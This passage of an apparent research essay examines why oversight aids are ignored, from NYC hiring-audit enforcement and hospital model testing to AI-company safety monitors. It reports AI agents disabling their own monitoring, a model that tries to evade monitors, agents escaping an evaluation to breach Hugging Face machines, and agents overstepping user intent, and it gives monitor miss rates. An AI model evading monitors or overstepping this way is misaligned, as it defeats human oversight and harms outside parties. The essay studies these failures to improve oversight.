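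The audits may also be poor. One client had no data on its applicants' gender and assumed that half were women. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the rules would let a dishonest colleague choose data that gave excellent results. An employer may therefore have good reason to give such an audit little weight. But some employers do respond to bad results. One auditor had clients who shared little data at first, then gave full access once the early results showed a problem.

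More audits have become public since the students' search. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 from the law's first 16 months, up from the 19 researchers had found after one month. Neither count shows whether an employer changed a tool because of an audit's findings.

### What the city's own reviewers missed

The closest match to Pennsylvania is the city department that enforces the law. Its staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had the same 32 reviewed and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These violations were unproven, but if even a third of them were real, the department missed most of the real ones.

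The department had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews, which was a kind of decision aid, and the city's technology office could have advised on the statistics. The Comptroller's auditors found that staff used neither when they decided whether a company might be breaking the law.

The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but when the auditors rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing.

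The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the technology office, but declined to study why it received so few complaints. Meyer and Rowan would expect a decoupled organisation to refuse such a study, but the department's acceptance of most other recommendations counts against that reading.

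It is also unclear whether the department had to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors thought it could look for violations without a complaint. If the auditors were right, the department relied on complaints by choice or habit rather than because the law required it.

### Whether hospitals test the models they buy

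American hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% of hospitals used such models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

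More than half of the hospitals that used models therefore had no local results on bias that they could have ignored. Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. This suggests that money and expertise matter, although richer hospitals may also have been checking their tools for longer.

The gap between 61% and 44% is harder to attribute to money alone, since a hospital that has tested a model for accuracy already has much of the data it needs to compare groups of patients. But it may not have reliable records of race, or enough patients in each group. If a model catches 80% of 50 deteriorating patients in one group and 70% of 50 in another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

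The survey's published figures do not show who receives the results or what they do with them. A technical team might find a model inaccurate without the doctors who see its warnings hearing about it. Duke avoided much of this separation by designing its sepsis model and the nurses' routine together, but few small hospitals could spend two years on one tool.

Researchers looking for non-use in hospitals would have to start with models that failed a local test and find out what each hospital did next. A hospital might switch the model off, change the score at which it issues a warning or ask the supplier to fix it. It might also record a reason for leaving the model unchanged, which would be an override. If nobody outside the technical team knew about the failure, the hospital would fit the Pennsylvania pattern.

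Counting the models that hospitals drop would not show why they dropped them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied cases in which organisations abandoned AI systems and found that the reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. The factors they list include cost, missing expertise and changed priorities. A hospital that drops a biased model may be doing so to save money, not because of the bias.

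### Public agencies and monitoring after launch

Public agencies in New York State have a similar shortage of tests. According to Government Technology, the state Comptroller's audit of their AI covered January 2019 to November 2024 and included systems that monitor prisoners' phone calls and detect fraudulent driving licence applications. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* (Werner, 2025) reports that agencies were largely left to regulate their own AI. They had no specific procedures for testing its accuracy and fairness, according to *New York State needs better oversight* (Public Personnel Law, 2025).

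The state's updated policy requires an agency to assign a person to oversee any AI system that makes decisions affecting the public. It also directs agencies to check how the system performs and document the outcomes. Without those checks, the overseer has little basis for stepping in. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They offer this as a framework and don't estimate how common the problem is.

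New York City's agencies report their own AI tools, and the city's technology office said the list published in March 2026 contained a record number (City & State, 2026). A longer list makes it easier to ask which systems an agency has tested, but it does not show that anyone has tested them or used the results.

General figures on monitoring deployed AI are weaker than they look. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) repeats a finding by the publisher Gradient Flow that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI they use. It does not give the number of organisations that answered or the survey questions. It also cites a finding that 9% of AI health tools registered with the American medical regulator have a plan for surveillance after launch. Even if that is accurate, it describes plans for the tools rather than what hospitals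 do with them. Neither figure is evidence that people ignore warnings, because an organisation that does not monitor its AI does not receive any.

### Whether anyone reads system cards

No published study appears to measure how often hospitals, employers or public agencies read the system cards of the models they use, or whether the cards change their decisions, so it is unknown whether system cards go unused the way Pennsylvania's label did.

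The closest evidence comes from New York's bias audits, which are also documents about an AI system that outsiders are supposed to find and act on. The students in *Null Compliance* clicked through an average of 19 web pages looking for an audit, and often failed to find one. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were. Eighteen employers had posted 13 different reports between them, and none explained its numbers well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

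A hospital's purchasing team should do better than a student with half an hour, since it can question the supplier and refuse to sign a contract. But a system card may not contain the information the team needs. The card describes a general model, while the hospital usually buys a product that another company has built on the model, adding its own instructions and data. A test of whether the model helps people make weapons is weak evidence of whether the product summarises a patient's notes correctly. A buyer who skips the card for this reason may be choosing sensibly.

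Researchers could study this by giving purchasing teams the documents for a fictional product, including a card that reports a serious weakness in the task the team wants done. They would count how many teams asked about the weakness, changed how they planned to use the product or rejected it. A second group would read about the same weakness on the first page of the sales documents. Comparing the two would show whether teams in the first group had missed the weakness or had seen it and did not care.

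### How the three predictions fare

The prediction about local norms is untested among deployers, because none of these studies measured habits before an aid arrived. Hospitals would be a good place to test it, because many buy models from their health record supplier, so researchers could compare hospitals that use the same model. If norms matter, hospitals that already reviewed their older alerts should respond more often when the new model fails a test, even after researchers account for differences in money and staff.

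Local Law 144 partly supports the prediction about contested aids. The audit requirement survived, and one round of comments slightly narrowed its reach. But the audits became more detailed, and the largest limits on the law's scope were already in the first draft. The prediction should therefore include loss of coverage, because even a detailed audit can have no effect on the many employers that decide they do not need one.

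Poor information is the best-supported explanation, but most of the evidence for it comes from a regulator, the city department, where complaints went astray and reviewers did not consult the experts. The employers' behaviour suggests a different cause. Those that paid for an audit and hid it already had the information they needed, so explaining the audit more clearly would not have helped and might have given them more reason to hide it.

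## Where the comparison with the courts fails

Nobody could make Pennsylvania's judges act on the label, because its recommendation was advisory and judges answer to voters rather than to the commission. An AI company can tell its engineers exactly what to do when an alert arrives, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

### A rule that makes stopping the default

The new rule covers alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

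Under the new rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The change matters most for alerts that nobody can settle quickly. As an invented example, suppose 100 alerts arrive, five of them about real problems, and staff correctly settle 60% of each kind within half an hour. If tests continue by default, staff stop three of the five real problems. If tests pause by default, they stop all five but also pause 38 harmless runs. Pausing by default is worthwhile if each pause delays work by an afternoon and a missed problem may end in another break-in, but less so if the needless pauses make engineers resent the monitor.

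The 30-minute rule might not have stopped the test in June. The rule is for reasoning monitors, and that alert came from a network security tool that had detected a program scanning for open connections. The responders also traced the scanning to a hacking test, and they might have thought this was enough to call the alert false.

OpenAI's planned escalation protocol fits the June case better. It will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. In July, someone clearly responsible for approving the restart might have asked what the agents had been doing before letting evaluations resume.

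But staff can follow a rule on paper while the work goes on as before, which is decoupling again. Engineers who find the pauses tiresome could declare each alert false in the 29th minute, or pause a run and restart it unchanged an hour later. Kentucky's judges met their duty to explain cash bail by writing "flight risk". OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, but it wouldn't stop someone from answering and clearing the alert without looking at it.

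A company's authority over its staff can also work against safety. Judges who order an unpopular report keep their jobs, but an engineer who pauses an expensive run depends on her managers' goodwill to keep hers. The managers can also suspend the rule, because OpenAI wrote it and no law requires it, whereas Pennsylvania's commission could not drop its tool even when nobody used it.

### Blocking without a reader

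When a monitor blocks actions automatically, nobody has to receive, notice or understand a warning, so the result depends only on how much the monitor covers and how well it detects danger.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", a second AI model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, followed by a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed after the slower check could be anywhere from about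 9% to 30%.

Automatic blocking therefore still requires a compromise between safety and convenience, but the company makes it once, when it sets the threshold, rather than leaving it to each reader. Users who dislike interruptions can press for a looser threshold, so the prediction about contested aids still applies.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. OpenAI's responders in June also found out what the agents were doing and let them continue. Deciding whether a known danger is acceptable is still difficult when software replaces the reader.

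OpenAI has a system that can automatically stop its customers' agents, but it has large gaps. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after the fact, so the agent may already have done damage. The system can stop only conversations that use certain technical features. Other requests can produce an alert but no stop, and one of OpenAI's interfaces is not covered. The alert contains only an identification number, which the customer's software must use to look up the concern, and the reason given may be blank. If it is, the customer knows little more than a Pennsylvania judge with the label. OpenAI advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

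### Approving by routine

Human approval may be a weak safeguard too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers to code with the agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

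The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

A tester who approves every request from an AI agent is over-relying on the agent and also failing to use the approval step, which is meant to make her check. In Pennsylvania the two errors were opposites because they concerned the same tool. Critics feared that judges would trust it too much, but judges ignored it. Overseeing an AI agent involves two systems, the agent and the oversight aid, and people who trust the agent have less reason to consult the aid.

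If this is right, people will neglect oversight aids more as agents improve. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves 100 a day without reading them will go 100 days on average before anything goes wrong. That experience will lead her to think checking is a waste of time. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They recommend making people justify important decisions in their own words, although Kentucky's bail forms suggest that such justifications can become formulaic.

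Real developers may be less careless than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to make auto mode the default. Its finding that users approve 97% of requests is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

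Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run individual commands. They can evidently be critical when asked about the work as a whole, though plans may also be wrong more often. An organisation could therefore ask people fewer, broader questions and leave routine commands to an automatic check.

Over-reliance is probably the larger danger for a developer who answers dozens of requests a day. It is less likely among AI companies' own reviewers, who see only a few dozen cases a week. The Pennsylvania case is a poor guide to the developer's work because judges made fewer decisions and each had much higher stakes.

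### AI agents as users and subjects

A defendant in Pennsylvania could not change the risk tool, and a person always decided whether to act on its output. AI agents now do much of the work that oversight aids are meant to check, and they can affect the aids. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine tasks and that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

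A model can also become harder to monitor without interfering with the monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Stack reports that Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. If the flags depended on that reasoning, some of the drop could reflect poorer detection rather than better behaviour.

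AI agents may also neglect warnings for organisational reasons of their own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

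The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving patients and saving money. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even a perfect program would have cost $1,445 a patient (27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, divided by 100).

Each team had a manager, which divided the work, and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest.

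The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the error if they found it. A team counted as having tested the program if any of its nine agents had. The single agent led by an average of 24 points across the models, but by 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. They call the problem diffusion of responsibility, with each agent looking after its own part and leaving the whole program to others.

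Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, worked much better, raising the average by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

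Compulsory reporting failed, which is a warning for human organisations because many of their escalation rules work the same way. A duty to report concerns does not help if nobody looks for problems. But the result may not carry over to people, and appointing a safety lead is much easier in an AI team. The researchers only had to change some instructions, while a company has to give one employee power over colleagues who may object.

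The study also used only Claude models, and an AI model judged whether agents had tested the program or ignored harm. The judge had to support its findings with quotations, but it was shown each run's final result, which may have influenced it. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points. Neither task required agents to respond to a safety monitor, so the study shows how they treat problems they could find themselves, but not how they treat alerts.

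The comparison with the courts therefore holds in part. Dividing work among agents can leave no one responsible for a danger, as it can among people. However, explanations based on a judge's pride, fear of surveillance or years of habit have no obvious equivalent in an agent that starts each task afresh.

### Useless advice and valid warnings

Pruss describes the final sentencing tool as "at best, useless" for judges. Following it could also have kept people in jail longer, so judges who ignored it probably did little harm and may have prevented some.

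OpenAI's June alert pointed to a real problem. In July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented this, since the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But it would have given staff more time to investigate.

Pruss's judgement does not apply to AI companies, and her explanation may apply only in part. She says that judges in Pennsylvania ignored the tool largely because it was useless to them, and that their poor understanding of it added to this. If a warning is useful, that main cause is missing, though people could still ignore the warning for other organisational reasons.

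The hospital evidence helps to answer this objection, because the bone-age radiologists made little use of an accurate tool that did not fit the way they worked. This suggests that the explanations based on norms and information can apply even when an aid's warnings are valid. The explanation based on concessions to critics should apply only where those concessions have made the aid less useful.

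Pruss also argues for abandoning risk tools because they use scarce resources without demonstrated benefits. The same argument would count against a safety monitor that uses a lot of computing and never changes a decision, but scrapping the monitor would be a poor remedy if its warnings were correct. A Pennsylvania judge without the label still has the sentencing guidelines and can question the defendant, while a company without the monitor may have no other way to notice what thousands of agents are doing.

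People also often decide in hindsight that something was "valid". The June responders did not know that a breach would follow, so the fair comparison is with what a careful reviewer would have done with the same information.

### Competition and delay

AI developers compete to release models, which gives them a reason to go ahead despite a warning they understand. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that the model sometimes tries to evade monitoring, and describes the company as selling a behaviour it has not solved. Courts do not compete to sentence faster, so someone who relied on the Pennsylvania case alone would underestimate this pressure.

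Courts face time pressure too. One of Pruss's interviewees said, "Anything that slows down processing will be met with resistance." The main difference is who bears the burden of the delay. A defendant may spend the extra weeks in jail when a judge orders a report, whereas a company that stops a test bears the cost itself, and those who benefit may be outsiders such as Hugging Face. Economists would expect the company to stop too rarely, unless it fears lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation.

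The best reply is that developers do sometimes slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down," according to the newsletter thezvi. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training. Thezvi also reports with approval that, on another occasion, the company paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's view that the industry's progress on alignment and monitoring does not justify "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

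These pauses show that competitive pressure does not always stop a company from pausing. But they followed problems that the company had already recognised, and a public breach gives even a competitive company reasons to be careful. They are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to an ambiguous alert shortly before a release. A researcher could measure the effect of competition by comparing alerts of similar severity and checking whether staff stop fewer tests when a planned release is close.

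### The missing ordinary cases

Pruss studied ordinary sentencing, and the commission's figures covered routine cases across the state. But most of what outsiders know about warnings inside AI companies comes from incidents. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Four large developers contributed information to the report. A list of such cases does not show how often staff handled a warning well.

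The law does little to fill this gap. OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face breach, as Platformer points out. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, according to Constantin, but an ignored alert that had no consequences would probably not count as a serious incident.

This selection can badly distort the picture. Suppose a company receives 1,000 serious warnings and acts on 900. Of the 100 it ignores, five lead to public incidents, while none of the 900 does. Every public incident will then involve an ignored warning, even though the company acted on 90% of them. (These numbers are invented too.)

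Successful use usually leaves little trace because nothing goes wrong. Anthropic has published three examples from its own offices. In one, auto mode stopped an agent from putting an internal report on a public website. In another, it flagged commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training. In the third, it detected that an agent told to arrange read-only access to billing was about to grant full administrative control. These examples come from an announcement promoting the feature, so they are selective, as are the incident reports, which cover only failures.

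A fair test would include every alert, not just the cases that became public. The company would log which team's work the alert concerned, who received it and when, whether they opened it, what they did and why. Later, reviewers would judge whether the alert had been valid. They should see only the information available at the time of the alert, not what the team decided or what happened next. Otherwise they will tend to call an alert valid because it preceded a disaster.

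The company could then compare how often staff acted on valid and false alerts. These invented results show how the explanations would differ:

| Valid alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | Staff usually judge alerts well |
| 80% | 80% | Staff follow the monitor without checking |
| 5% | 5% | Staff mostly ignore the monitor |
| 30% | 5% | Staff can tell the difference but often let real problems continue |

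Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should pause many runs that turn out to be harmless, so the log must record the first response separately from the final decision. A team is using the monitor properly if it pauses often and then investigates, but not if it pauses every run and restarts it without investigating.

The log would miss dangers that produced no alert, so staff should also plant some known problems. The company could publish totals for each team without revealing what the alerts were about, and outside assessors could check a sample of the entries.

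Such a test would be slow. A company that receives 50 alerts a week, one in five of them valid, would need about 50 weeks to collect 50 valid alerts for each of ten teams. Even then, it could estimate a typical team's response rate only to within about 14 percentage points. Planted alerts would speed this up, provided staff could not tell them from real ones.
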